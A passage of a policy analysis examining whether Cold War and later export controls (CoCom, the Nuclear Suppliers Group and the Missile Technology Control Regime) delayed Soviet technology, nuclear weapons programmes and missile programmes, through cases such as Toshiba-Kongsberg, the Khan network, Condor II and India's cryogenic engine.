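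The panel thought that nobody could compare costs and benefits in strictly quantitative terms. Intelligence agencies could rarely show that a Western dual-use item had contributed substantially to a Soviet weapon. The National Academies' *Findings and Key Judgments of the Panel* explains that there was also no agreed test of military importance. One official might restrict only goods destined for weapons, while another might include any automated production line. A third might object to subsidised grain because it freed Soviet resources for the army.

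The Los Angeles Times, working from a draft, reported that the study had found no significant improvement in national security from the controls. The published report was more favourable to them. It called the justification for controls compelling and concluded that they made it harder and more expensive for the Soviet Union to acquire technology but rarely stopped it completely.

### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the quiet propellers

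The best-known breach of CoCom's rules began in 1980, when the Soviet Union tried to buy Japanese machines for cutting sophisticated ship propellers. No CoCom member could legally sell them. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba, wanted the $17 million contract and colluded with a Norwegian firm, Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, according to the Christian Science Monitor. Lawyers Toshiba hired to investigate concluded that Toshiba Machine's top management had knowingly authorised the sales.

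In late 1983 and early 1984, the Soviet Union received several high-precision, nine-axis milling machines. Kongsberg supplied the computer controllers and software that enabled them to cut complex shapes. *The Toshiba Kongsberg case*, from King's College London, describes how the firms deceived their governments. Japanese officials were told that the machines were a simpler model, which CoCom's rules permitted, for a civilian electricity project in Leningrad. A Kongsberg representative told the Norwegian trade ministry that the controllers were for less sophisticated machinery. The equipment went to the Baltic factory in Leningrad, where specialists installed the controllers. The deal also included four five-axis machines and a five-year service agreement, which gave the buyer the technical support that illegal purchases often lack.

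American intelligence learned of the sale in 1986, after the machines had been running for some time. According to a chronology in *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Japan rejected American complaints twice that year and denied involvement again in early 1987. It opened an investigation in April, after the story reached the American press, and admitted the violation by July. Congress imposed sanctions on the firms in 1988. The scandal also weakened the campaign to loosen American controls, according to *Multinational Monitor* (1987).

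According to the official American account, the machines let the Soviet Union mass-produce quieter propellers, which made its submarines and surface warships much harder to detect and track. The 1991 National Academies report accepts this account and calls the sale perhaps the most damaging of the decade. Marks cites an estimate that new tracking systems to counter the quieter submarines could have cost the Pentagon as much as $8 billion.

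Other specialists doubted that the machines had made so much difference so soon. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale* cites experts who attributed the quieter Soviet submarines to broad technical progress that was already well under way. The naval analyst Norman Polmar thought it "highly unlikely" that the machines had helped to quiet the latest attack submarines, the Sierra and Akula classes, because the equipment had arrived too late. He expected it to help in the long run by making high-quality propellers faster and cheaper to produce, and possibly quieter.

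According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*, the company claimed that the Soviet Union already had French equipment of this kind. If so, the Japanese machines would have added less, but Toshiba had an obvious reason to say this. American officials had motives too, and according to the CIA article, many in the Defense Department used and leaked the intelligence to argue for sharp increases in submarine funding. Official ratings still put the United States ahead in submarine detection in 1990, although such a broad rating could miss a real loss.

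The Soviet Union received the machines about three years after seeking them. CoCom's ban may explain part of that wait, but a legal order for large, specialised machines would also have taken time. According to Polmar, the purchase mainly improved later production, so even this well-documented case does not give a reliable estimate of how long the control delayed quieter submarines.

### Why Soviet technology stayed behind

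The 1987 panel estimated the Soviet lag at five to ten years on average for most kinds of dual-use technology. In 1991, its successor still found a lag at least as long in most key areas. If computer performance doubled every two years, as in the earlier example, a state five to ten years behind would have computers with about a sixth to a thirty-second of the performance of its rivals' machines. The panels did not publish a separate figure in years for computers or chips, but official ratings placed the United States ahead in both fields in 1986 and 1990.

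Those ratings covered 20 areas of military technology. The United States led in 13 of them in 1986 and in 15 in 1990, while the Soviet Union took the lead in two for the first time, conventional warheads and armour materials. The two years are not exactly comparable, because the later list dropped nuclear warheads and split materials into two categories. The ratings nevertheless suggest that years of Soviet acquisition had not closed the overall gap.

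Copying was a poor way to catch up in microelectronics. Engineers could work out a chip's design from a captured sample, but making it in quantity required the right equipment, pure materials and long experience with the process. The National Academies panel noted that American firms needed considerable time to reproduce their own products at foreign subsidiaries, even with full access to the manufacturing details. Soviet engineers had far less help, and by the time they had reproduced a Western design, Western firms had usually moved on to newer ones. The panel thought that reliance on outdated Western equipment might even have widened the gap in computing.

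Central planning made new technology hard to use, whatever its source. Factory managers often ignored orders to innovate because they feared missing short-term production quotas. Secrecy separated research institutes from each other and from the design bureaus that needed their results, so scientists duplicated work and new methods spread slowly. These problems would have remained even if CoCom had lifted every control.

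Soviet weapons were often as modern as those Western forces had in service, even though the Soviet civilian economy was far behind. The military had first claim on scientists, money and domestic technology, which suggests that Soviet priorities mattered a great deal. But it also had first claim on stolen and smuggled Western goods, so the contrast between the military and civilian sectors does not clearly separate the effects of domestic causes from those of export controls. Slow Western procurement also narrowed the gap in weapons.

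Some writers give CoCom much more credit. Marks argues that export controls were critical to the West's success in the Cold War, and ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that CoCom essentially "worked". Marks points to how outdated Russian society looked to visitors after 1989, but central planning could equally explain this. He also notes that the Soviet bloc had largely chosen to isolate itself from Western trade. This isolation made the controls easier to enforce, but it would have restricted the flow of technology even without them.

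*Hard Then, Harder Now* argues the opposite, that the Soviet Union fell behind for reasons other than a failure to obtain key technologies. Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, also looked for lessons in the Soviet case. According to a summary by its publisher, the Hoover Institution, their review concludes that control lists can restrict particular technologies, but organisations able to attract and manage talent probably matter more to a country's technological position.

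The 1987 panel came closest to describing a world without controls. It thought even an influx of Western technology was unlikely to let the Soviet Union narrow the gap substantially, as long as the West kept innovating rapidly. If that is right, domestic weaknesses explain most of the lag. However, the panel was judging the Soviet system as it then stood, and it allowed that Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms might change that system.

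Controls probably had their greatest effect on what the panel called keystone equipment, machines used to make large quantities of other goods. A few smuggled precision grinders or chipmaking tools might remove a bottleneck across an industry, whereas a few smuggled computers would rarely change the military balance. The National Academies report found the benefits of controls concentrated in a narrow range of products, including advanced chipmaking equipment, very fast computers and extremely precise test instruments. In 1991, the Soviet Union still depended on some Western technology that it could not make itself, or only at enormous expense.

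## Did nuclear supplier controls slow weapons programmes?

The Soviet Union was CoCom's target, but in 1975 it helped the United States set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Neither superpower wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons, and together they could press most of the governments that sold nuclear technology. New nuclear-armed states became rarer afterwards. Supplier controls probably explain part of that change, most clearly in South Korea. Pakistan, Libya and Iran all evaded the controls, but weak industry and bad decisions also delayed their programmes by years, and it is hard to separate that delay from the delay caused by refused sales.

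A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Enrichment concentrates the isotope uranium-235, and reprocessing separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* calls these the most sensitive nuclear technologies because both can produce weapon-grade material. Most power reactors also run on lightly enriched uranium, so suppliers cannot treat enrichment as purely military. From January 1976, the suppliers' guidelines asked members not to sell enrichment or reprocessing plants to countries that had none. Suppliers continued to sell reactors under international inspection. A government that could not buy a whole plant could still try to assemble one from dual-use parts.

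### India before the controls, South Korea after them

Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that competition between sellers lets most countries get the bomb. A seller afraid of losing an order will cut its price, offer a better reactor or relax the conditions on its use. She illustrates the buyer's advantage with a formula. A buyer that has ten possible suppliers and sets four against each other at a time can choose the four in 10! ÷ (4! × 6!) = 210 ways. If six of the ten refuse to sell, only one combination is left. No government would try every combination, but the calculation shows how quickly a buyer's choices shrink when suppliers act together.

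India obtained its nuclear technology before supplier controls could slow its weapons programme. Homi Bhabha, the head of its atomic energy commission, visited Moscow in July 1955 while American officials were arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay. Indian officials later volunteered details of what the Soviet Union could provide. Britain, afraid of coming third behind France and the United States, supplied the design of India's first research reactor that year. Canada and the United States completed the sale of a larger one in 1956, with American heavy water to run it. An American company also contributed to the design of India's reprocessing plant, apparently without needing an export licence. India produced its first plutonium in 1964 and tested a nuclear device in 1974.

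Even with eager sellers, India took eighteen years to get from the larger reactor to a test. Gheorghe traces India's interest in a nuclear option mainly to China's first test in 1964, so India was in no hurry for much of that time. It got the means to build a bomb from an open market well before it chose to use them.

South Korea tried a similar approach in the 1970s. Alarmed when the Nixon administration began to reduce the American military presence abroad in 1969, it sought heavy-water reactors from Canada and a reprocessing plant from France. In 1975, American analysts thought it could have a nuclear weapon within ten years. The United States then persuaded France to withdraw its offer in return for compensation. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors unless South Korea dropped the French deal, and the United States threatened to stop funding reactors it had already sold. The South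 Korean government began to back down in January 1976. Its scientists later experimented with uranium enrichment in a laboratory but realised they could not make enough for a bomb there, and by 1981 the government had decided to give up.

South Korea is probably the best single case for the controls, because someone estimated at the time that it might have a weapon by about 1985 if it got the French plant. It still has none. But the estimate concerned what the country could do, and its government might have stopped anyway. The threats to cut off reactor finance and end all nuclear trade also went well beyond refusing a licence. Miller's argument that American sanctions deter states dependent on the United States explains the outcome about as well as supplier controls do.

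To study the wider pattern, Gheorghe used material from twenty archives to identify the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment or reprocessing plants. She then compared the trade with the number of new nuclear-armed states in each period. The last column is calculated by simple division.

| Period | Great powers | New nuclear-armed states | Per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
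| 1945–1974 | Two, in intense rivalry | 7 | 2.3 |
| 1975–1990 | Two, in milder rivalry | 2 | 1.3 |
| 1991–2014 | One | 1 | 0.4 |

Gheorghe argues that great-power rivalry determines whether suppliers cooperate. In the 1950s the superpowers competed to sell to countries like India. When relations improved, they could run a cartel together, and they pressed France and West Germany to join it. After 1991 the United States could enforce the rules almost alone. Gheorghe expects the controls to weaken as the world moves towards several competing great powers.

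The decline is real, but the table overstates it a little. The seven early cases include the United States and Britain, the only two of the ten countries that Gheorghe does not list as having drawn on the nuclear market. Without them, the first rate falls to 1.7 per decade. With only ten countries, she also cannot easily separate the cartel's effect from those of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and American sanctions. She counted sales of whole plants, not trade in parts. Her figures therefore support the ban on selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, but they cannot show whether licensing dual-use parts had any effect.

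Two episodes fit Gheorghe's theory badly, because both happened when, by her account, control should have been strongest. In 2001, Russia shipped fuel to India's Tarapur reactors over the objections of nearly every other member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 2008, at the request of the United States, the dominant power, the group exempted India from the rule that buyers must accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities (Carnegie Endowment, 2013). Neither episode involved an enrichment or reprocessing plant, however. The few sales of such plants that the group has allowed since 1991 went to states that already had the technology.

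### What foreign help implies about refusing it

Other scholars have asked whether countries that received nuclear help were more likely to seek or build weapons. Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) covers sensitive help, meaning enrichment, reprocessing or weapon designs. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, uses the book to count at least fourteen such transfers between 1958 and 2002. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Atomic Assistance* (2012) argues more broadly that peaceful assistance programmes also cause nuclear insecurity. *Supply to Deny*, an article in the *Journal of Global Security Studies*, summarises recent research as finding that many forms of assistance make recipients more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

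Refusing help would not necessarily lower the odds of a weapons programme by as much as receiving help appears to raise them, partly because governments that already want a bomb have a reason to ask for help. In an invented example, 10 of 50 recipients (20 percent) start a weapons programme, against 5 of 100 other states (5 percent), so help appears to quadruple the risk. But if 8 of the 10 had decided on a weapon before they asked, only 2 of the remaining 42 recipients started a programme, which is again about 5 percent, and the help made no difference to who started. Researchers can adjust for known signs of interest in a bomb, such as a hostile neighbour, but adjusting for a secret decision is much harder.

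A refused buyer may also find another government willing to sell. At a Carnegie Endowment (2010) discussion of his book, Kroenig argued that states are particularly worrying suppliers because they have the resources and expertise to help a programme and can undermine export controls. His findings therefore support coordination between suppliers more than refusals by any one country.

Outside help does not always speed up a weapons programme. Montgomery finds that the fourteen transfers had limited success and that those who seek help are often the least able to use it. A country without precision engineers, for example, may gain little from the drawings of a precision machine, in which case refusing to supply them would not have delayed its programme much.

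Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, accepts that a nuclear energy programme increases a state's technical ability to build weapons, but argues that it also makes a parallel weapons programme easier to detect. *Supply to Deny* goes further, arguing that nuclear supply strengthens nonproliferation because suppliers can offer help to countries that promise not to build weapons. Neither argument supports unrestricted sales of enrichment plants, but both suggest that under the strictest possible controls, suppliers would lose some influence over other states and some information about their nuclear activities.

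### Could almost any state build a centrifuge?

The strongest challenge to supplier controls concerns the gas centrifuge, a tube that spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope moves towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. Because each centrifuge enriches the gas so little, an enrichment plant connects hundreds or thousands of them. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly all states could build the basic 1960s version without foreign help or any material that export controls can restrict. He relies on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret studies by the American and British governments.

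According to Montgomery, Kemp estimates that countries developing a simple centrifuge on their own took two years on average to complete the design. These "subcritical" centrifuges have rotors short enough to stay below the speed at which they would start to bend and vibrate. Two years is a short time for a government planning a weapons programme. If the rest of the work went as quickly, supplier controls could delay a programme by at most a few years, because the country could make its own centrifuges.

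Export controls can delay a state's first nuclear weapon even if they don't delay its first working centrifuge. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state needs 1,000 centrifuges running for five years to enrich enough uranium for its first weapon. With free access to foreign motors, bearings and machine tools, it could build all 1,000 in one year. Without that access, it builds 250 a year and needs four years. If it starts enriching only when the plant is complete, the controls have delayed its uranium by three years. It must then turn the uranium into metal, shape it and build the rest of the weapon, and those steps may need controlled equipment too.

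Kemp's claim about materials partly answers this. If the basic machine needs nothing that suppliers can control, a state can build many of them without imports, and the three-year delay shrinks. But a workshop that can make ten good rotors by hand may struggle to make a thousand identical ones. The history of twenty national programmes is good evidence that states can build the basic machine, but weaker evidence about how long a determined but poorly industrialised state would need to complete a programme, especially if the countries that succeeded quickly had better engineers than those that worry suppliers now.

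Some purchasing patterns also suggest that domestic production does not fully replace imports. The Belfer Center reports that even China, India and Pakistan, which have sophisticated industries, continued to buy dual-use goods illicitly. They may have needed parts they could not make, or they may just have found smuggling cheaper than setting up a production line. If smuggling was just cheaper, the controls added some expense but perhaps very little delay.

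Kemp also thinks a secret centrifuge programme is enormously difficult to detect. A centrifuge plant can be fairly compact, and a government that buys nothing abroad leaves no orders for customs officers or intelligence services to notice. Montgomery is somewhat more hopeful, because a building full of centrifuges gives off heat, which probably helped outsiders find North Korea's covert enrichment site at Kangson. Kemp concludes that policy may have to concentrate on why governments want nuclear weapons, since controlling the technology will no longer be enough.

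If nearly every state could build a simple centrifuge, the states that most wanted one should have built their own. Pakistan started to but abandoned the effort, and Libya and Iran bought another country's design.

### Pakistan and the Khan network

Export controls that do not stop a weapons programme may still push it towards a worse technology or a less reliable seller. Lisa Langdon Koch's *Frustration and Delay* (2019) examines these secondary effects of supply-side controls. In her other work, she treats a weapons programme as a series of decisions to speed up or turn back, which leaders make as resources and threats change. On that view, each refusal to supply matters partly because it gives a hesitant government another chance to stop.

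In the mid-1970s France hoped to sell sensitive nuclear technology to Pakistan, South Korea and Iran, but Pakistan's plutonium effort stalled. Pakistan also had plans for a simple subcritical centrifuge. Then A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European nuclear fuel consortium, and Pakistan changed its enrichment programme to use them.

Urenco had abandoned the centrifuge design before Khan took it. Its several rotor sections, joined by flexible bellows, made it much harder to build than the centrifuge Pakistan had been planning. The drawings were incomplete and inaccurate, and they left out tacit knowledge, such as why the designers had chosen certain materials or dimensions. Pakistani industry could not make many of the parts, so Khan set up a network of foreign suppliers. Pakistan took six years to complete the design, compared with the average of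 two years that Kemp found for simpler centrifuges.

The four extra years do not measure what export controls achieved, because Pakistan lost them by dropping its own project for a stolen design. Nobody had refused it the simple centrifuge. Controls may have contributed indirectly, since a government that could have bought a complete foreign plant would hardly have depended on stolen drawings. A French reprocessing plant might have given Pakistan a bomb sooner, but that is a separate comparison, which would require an estimate of how long Pakistan would have taken to build and run the plant.

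Khan's network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The table compares the nuclear programmes of these three states and Iraq, drawing mainly on Montgomery and the Carnegie Endowment. None of the four states could openly buy a complete enrichment plant from a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

| State | What it obtained | What held it up | Dated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Stolen Urenco plans, then parts from foreign firms | A difficult design, weak industry and rivalry between its uranium and plutonium projects | Six years to complete the centrifuge design |
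| Iraq | Dual-use goods, often through front companies | Defeat in the 1991 Gulf War | Inspectors exposed the programme in 1991, before it had a bomb |
| Libya | Centrifuge plans and parts from Khan | Too few trained people and an unclear motive | Western governments intercepted a shipment in 2003 |
| Iran | Centrifuge plans and parts from Khan | A poor design, slow home production and sabotage | First test of a centrifuge based on a new design in 2009 |
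| North Korea | Khan's better P-2 design, and aluminium tubes from abroad | Little, once it made the parts itself | Home production probably by 2009 |

Iraq's programme is the hardest of these to interpret. The war cut it short, so no one knows when it would otherwise have finished. Iraq was also buying before the suppliers' dual-use list existed, so its progress is a poor test of the controls that followed. Its progress does show that a state could advance a long way by buying only parts.

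Libya came closest to buying a ready-made programme, yet it built almost nothing with what it received. Khan later said that the Libyans and Iranians "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". He had an obvious interest in playing down the importance of his sales, but Libya's results support his claim. Montgomery describes the Libyan programme as nonexistent and thinks it may have been meant partly as a bargaining chip. Gheorghe lists Libya among the outsiders capable of selling enrichment technology, but this seems to overstate its capability.

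Iran kept going for longer. It recognised that the original centrifuge was poor, but could not test a replacement based on a new design until 2009. By then, foreign intelligence services had learned a good deal about the machines from the network, which helped saboteurs attack Iran's enrichment plant, including with the Stuxnet computer virus. Iran nevertheless acquired enough enrichment capability for Gheorghe to count it as a "hedger", a state that could produce bomb material at short notice.

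### Did the network speed these programmes up?

Montgomery argues that the spread of Khan's centrifuges slowed proliferation. Buyers got a weak machine that was hard to make, and because they all used the same parts, suspicious orders became easier to recognise. American and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping technology to Libya. They had penetrated the network so thoroughly that in 2003 they could track parts from the factory to the *BBC China*, the German-owned ship where the parts were intercepted. The discovery of the network exposed Pakistan's programme and parts of its customers' plans.

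The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Outlawing State Sponsored Nuclear Procurement Programs* (2016) concludes that illicit state purchasing played a crucial role in advancing the Iranian and North Korean programmes. Gheorghe credits Pakistani technology with making Iran a nuclear hedger and North Korea a nuclear-armed state.

The disagreement is largely about what the buyers would have done otherwise. Khan's design held Iran back if Iran would have built a simple centrifuge in two years without it, but even a bad design was a great help if Iran would otherwise have had no centrifuge for a decade. Iran and Libya found it hard to make the parts even with the drawings, so it seems doubtful that either could have designed and mass-produced its own centrifuge within two years. For Iran at least, the network probably saved time overall, though less than a working plant from a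 legal supplier would have.

North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so its centrifuges did not bring that date forward. But enriched uranium has since added to its stockpile, and controls that kept the centrifuges out would have limited that growth.

Warnings from purchases can also mislead. The size of the aluminium tubes North Korea ordered suggested uranium enrichment, and samples of its tubes were later found to carry traces of highly enriched uranium. Iraq's order for aluminium tubes also looked suspicious to some analysts, but those tubes were for rocket motors. Smugglers also learn, and an arrest that closes one network may teach the next to avoid its mistakes. *A Resilience Framework for Understanding Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks* argues that policymakers usually react to new smuggling methods only after they have been used, because they pay too little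 attention to how networks adapt.

### Programmes that delayed themselves

The political scientist Jacques Hymans offers bad management as a rival explanation for slow programmes. Montgomery cites his *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) among several works on poor governance. These works suggest that non-military regimes built around one ruler pursue nuclear weapons more often than other regimes but succeed less often. Scientists who depend on a ruler's favour may have good reason to promise too much and hide failures.

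Pakistan fits parts of this account. Its uranium and plutonium programmes competed destructively, and Khan worked with little or no oversight, which must have made it easier for him to replace a sensible project with his own. The suppliers caused none of these problems. Libya supports Hymans's argument even more strongly, because it got past the export controls and still failed. Lifting the controls might therefore not have helped it much.

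But the comparison is imperfect, because Libya did not receive what a legal buyer would have received. Khan's customers got incomplete plans and used or broken parts, without the designers' experience or any quality control. A French or German company selling openly would have installed new equipment, trained the operators and returned to make repairs. Good managers could have achieved more with Khan's parts, but running the programme would have taken less skill if the parts had been good.

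North Korea is hard to explain with a theory based mainly on regime type. Few governments are more dominated by one ruler, yet it chose the better of Khan's designs and moved quickly to make the parts at home. Motive also matters. Japan, Sweden, Switzerland, Australia and West Germany all explored nuclear weapons but went no further, apparently because they had no clear reason to continue, so neither supplier controls nor bad management is a likely explanation for their restraint.

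Export controls and programme management probably interact more than the debate over which one explains delays implies. Montgomery notes that export controls and sabotage delay centrifuge programmes most when a country cannot easily make centrifuges itself. A capable state can replace a refused part within months, while a badly run one may wait years for a smuggler to find it. The same refusal can therefore cause a long delay in Libya and almost none in North Korea. Suppliers cannot easily predict the delay when they write a control list, because it depends on how well a secret programme is run.

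## Did missile technology controls slow missile programmes?

In 1987 the United States and six allies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime to make missiles that could carry nuclear weapons harder to get. By 2012 far fewer countries were pursuing long-range ballistic missiles than in the 1980s. The regime probably contributed to this decline, mainly in countries that also wanted aid, trade or good relations with the United States. It did much less to hold back North Korea, Iran and India, and cruise missiles and drones spread despite it.

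### What the regime forbids and what it only restrains

Category I of the regime's control list covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, along with major parts such as rocket stages, engines and guidance sets. It includes satellite launch rockets because their technology is virtually identical to that of ballistic missiles, as Bowen (1997) explains in *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation*. Members agree to a "strong presumption to deny" these exports, whatever the buyer's purpose. They may approve one on rare occasions if the buyer's government gives binding assurances and the seller's government takes responsibility for the end use. The only outright ban in the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer* is on exports of Category I production facilities, which members will not authorise "until further notice".

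Category II consists mostly of dual-use items, such as propellants, structural materials and navigation equipment. Members review these exports case by case and have much more freedom to approve them. In 1992 and 1993 they added complete missiles that can fly 300 kilometres with any payload, because a chemical or biological warhead can weigh far less than a nuclear one. If a government judges that a buyer intends to use any missile or listed item to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, the presumption of denial applies to that sale too.

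A Pentagon working group drafted the payload and range thresholds in 1983. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reprints an account by Richard Speier, one of the American negotiators. A weapons laboratory had estimated that the lightest nuclear payload a new nuclear state was likely to develop would weigh 450 to 1,000 kilograms. The group took 300 kilometres as the shortest range likely to interest military planners in Korea, the most compact region where it expected such missiles to spread. It wanted to stop countries from buying missiles openly. It thought that a ban on exporting complete missiles and factories would force buyers to assemble missiles at home from smaller pieces, which is difficult.

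A missile can also fly farther if it carries less, which makes the threshold easy to dispute. China maintained that its M-11 missile, with a range of 280 kilometres, fell below the limit. American officials replied that it could fly more than 300 kilometres with a smaller warhead and still carry over 500 kilograms.

### Fewer programmes, depending on the count

Karp's *Stemming the Spread of Missiles* (2012) and Spector's *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (2018) give the most useful long-run counts of missile states. Both are broadly favourable to the regime, but they count different things. The table's cruise missile figures come from Alberque and Wright's *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* (2021).

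| Source | States counted | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karp | Moving into long-range rocketry, including space launchers | More than 24 (late 1970s) | "Declined significantly" (2012) |
| Karp | Considering or developing intercontinental missiles | About 12 (late 1980s) | 4 (2012) |
| Spector | Holding missiles above the threshold and nuclear or chemical weapons | None given | 10 (2018) |
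| Spector | Holding such missiles without those weapons | None given | At least 5 (2018) |
| Alberque and Wright | Possessing cruise missiles | 3 (1987) | 23 (2021) |

Only Karp's counts show a fall in ballistic missile programmes. His clearest figure, a drop from about a dozen states to four, counts states with missile ambitions, which are hard to measure. Some countries left the list of concerns because the United States and its allies stopped seeing them as threats. South Korea joined the regime in 2001 after winning assurances that it could keep smaller missiles and build larger space launchers. It had also agreed a missile range limit with the United States, which later raised the limit to 800 kilometres and abolished it in 2021.

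Spector's snapshot covers the missiles a state holds, wherever they came from. It includes Saudi Arabia, which bought its missiles from China in 1988 and did not need a missile programme of its own, so subtracting his figures from Karp's would be meaningless.

Neither Karp nor Spector says how much of the improvement the regime caused. Karp also credits the end of the Cold War and the decline of wars between states. Spector thinks that outside events, such as new governments and the collapse of the Soviet Union, helped in almost every success, but that the regime's standards let diplomats take advantage of these events. Karp doubts that technical barriers stopped countries such as Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Taiwan, and argues that they accepted a principle against spreading missiles. If he is right, refused licences mattered less than the bargaining around them. Bowen gives the controls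 more credit, saying they dramatically slowed the spread of missiles by making it more expensive and politically harder.

Waheguru Pal Singh Sidhu, writing in the Arms Control Association's *Looking Back* for the twentieth anniversary of the regime, calls the regime's achievements "minimal at best and dubious at worst". He is judging whether having fewer missiles limited the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, a harder test than whether missile programmes slowed. He accepts that the technology embargo contributed to the strongest cases, but thinks domestic politics and better regional security mattered at least as much in Argentina, Brazil, Libya and South Africa.

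Sidhu also argues that the regime did not significantly slow the missile programmes of India, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, and may have strengthened domestic support for them. He points to the missile tests that followed the regime's creation, including Israeli tests from 1987 and Indian ones in 1988 and 1989. This timing is weak evidence, because engineers must have begun work on those missiles well before the regime existed.

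The number of states counted as having cruise missiles, which fall under the same threshold, rose from three in 1987 to 23. Karp attributes the spread to the technology becoming simpler, overlapping with that of ordinary aircraft, and gaining legitimacy because leading members used it themselves. The rise may be somewhat overstated. Argentina sank a British destroyer with French Exocet missiles in 1982, so the 1987 figure presumably leaves out anti-ship missiles. Still, the rules clearly achieved less where members had little wish to restrain themselves.

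### Condor II

Condor II was an Argentine rocket with a planned range of 800 to 1,000 kilometres. Argentina said it was for launching satellites. In July 1988 American intelligence revealed that the project was meant to provide Egypt and Iraq with 200 missiles each.

By then the regime's members knew that some of their own companies were involved. In the winter of 1987–88, months after the regime began, it emerged that numerous West European firms were supplying Condor II with technology and expertise. Swedish and Swiss suppliers were also helping, though neither country had joined the regime yet. At the regime's first policy meeting, in Rome in September 1988, members stressed the need to restrain the project. The United States pressed Italy and West Germany to enforce their controls properly and helped them do so.

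Argentina announced the end of Condor II in 1990. Bowen attributes this largely to the members' embargo on technology and to American diplomatic pressure. The United States also used a RAND study of Brazil's rocket programme to argue that a new space launcher was unlikely to recover its development costs. Partly because of Condor II, Congress passed a law punishing firms that broke the regime's rules, but it did so only in November 1990, too late to have had much influence.

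Argentina also had a new president. Carlos Menem took office in July 1989 and wanted close relations with the United States, so giving up the missile had political benefits for him that it might not have had for his predecessor. The embargo probably made the choice easier by making the project slower and more expensive. But members began a joint effort against the project only in late 1988, so Argentina was under serious pressure for about two years at most.

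Money mattered more in Egypt, whose decision Sidhu attributes partly to about $2 billion a year in American aid and partly to its "cold peace" with Israel. Iraq left because it was starting an ambitious missile programme of its own. It fired modified versions of the Scud, an older Soviet missile, at American forces and their allies in the 1991 Gulf War.

The end of Condor II therefore denied Argentina the missile but may have delayed Iraq very little. Even Iraq's other programme relied on suppliers in the founding states of the Missile Technology Control Regime. In its December 2002 declaration to the UN Security Council, Iraq listed nine American companies, seven British and one French among its suppliers of missile technology.

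### India's cryogenic engine

A cryogenic engine burns liquefied gases, usually hydrogen and oxygen, kept extremely cold. It gets more thrust from each kilogram of fuel than other rocket engines, which makes it valuable for lifting heavy satellites. India wanted one for the upper stage of the GSLV, a launcher designed to put 2,000-kilogram satellites into orbit 36,000 kilometres up.

The United States had already persuaded France not to approve exports of rocket engine technology to India. Around the end of 1990, the Soviet space organisation Glavkosmos agreed to supply India with cryogenic engines and the technology to produce them. The Soviet Union had promised in June 1990 to follow the regime's guidelines, and it said the deal was consistent with them. The United States disagreed and feared that India would divert the technology to missiles, as it had diverted civilian technology to military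 programmes before.

The American government imposed sanctions on the Russian and Indian organisations involved. (A photo caption in Alberque and Wright's article dates these sanctions to 2001, but Bowen places them before President Bush left office in January 1993.) It also made ending the deal a condition of Russia's entry into the satellite launch market and its role in the International Space Station. Russia gave up the technology transfer in 1993 but still sold India some finished engines. Access to Western space business influenced this decision at least as much as the rules of the regime, which Russia had not yet joined.

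India first successfully flew a home-built cryogenic stage in January 2014, about twenty years after the 1993 denial. The denial caused only part of that gap, because India would have needed time to build and test an engine even with Russian help. If, hypothetically, that work had taken eight years, India would have succeeded in 2001, and the delay from the denial would be thirteen years. If it had taken fifteen years, the delay would be six.

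Problems with the engine explain part of the wait. The first flight of India's own stage failed in April 2010, and the first success came nearly four years later. Russian engineers might have helped prevent that failure, but new rocket engines often fail even in countries with long experience of building them. The denial probably delayed India in learning to make the engine by several years, and perhaps by more than a decade. It delayed satellite launches much less, since the GSLV first flew in 2001 with a Russian engine.

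The denial seems to have done little to delay the Indian missiles that prompted it. Cryogenic fuel is poorly suited to military missiles because they have to stand ready for long periods, and the fuel boils away unless kept extremely cold. India first tested the Agni, with a projected range of 2,500 kilometres, in 1989. By 2012, before its cryogenic stage had flown successfully, India was developing the Agni-5, with a range of about 5,000 kilometres.

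Spector nevertheless counts India among the regime's successes, arguing that it impeded India's long-range rocket systems in the 1990s. Other refusals to supply parts may have slowed the Agni, but the engine case is not evidence of a delay. Sidhu thinks the embargo had the opposite effect, because Indian officials justified making components at home partly as a way to reduce vulnerability to "embargoes/denial regimes". That may have been a convenient argument for a programme the government wanted anyway. India joined the regime in 2016 without having to give up its long-range missiles.

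### North Korea and Iran as suppliers

North Korea began exporting ballistic missiles in 1987, the year the Missile Technology Control Regime started. The other major exporters at the time were the Soviet Union and China. Pollack (2011) compares four kinds of policy against the spread of missiles and rates export-control diplomacy as partly effective, because Russia and China had accepted the regime's limits, or similar ones, by the early 1990s. North Korea accepted no such limits. It sold Scuds and the technology to make them to Iran and Syria, and supplied Iran and Pakistan with the Nodong, which has a range of about 1,000 kilometres.

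For countries that bought missiles from North Korea, the delay depended more on North Korea's production and prices than on the rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime. But most of North Korea's exports were Scuds or used related technology, so a country that wanted a more advanced missile still had to develop it or find another seller.

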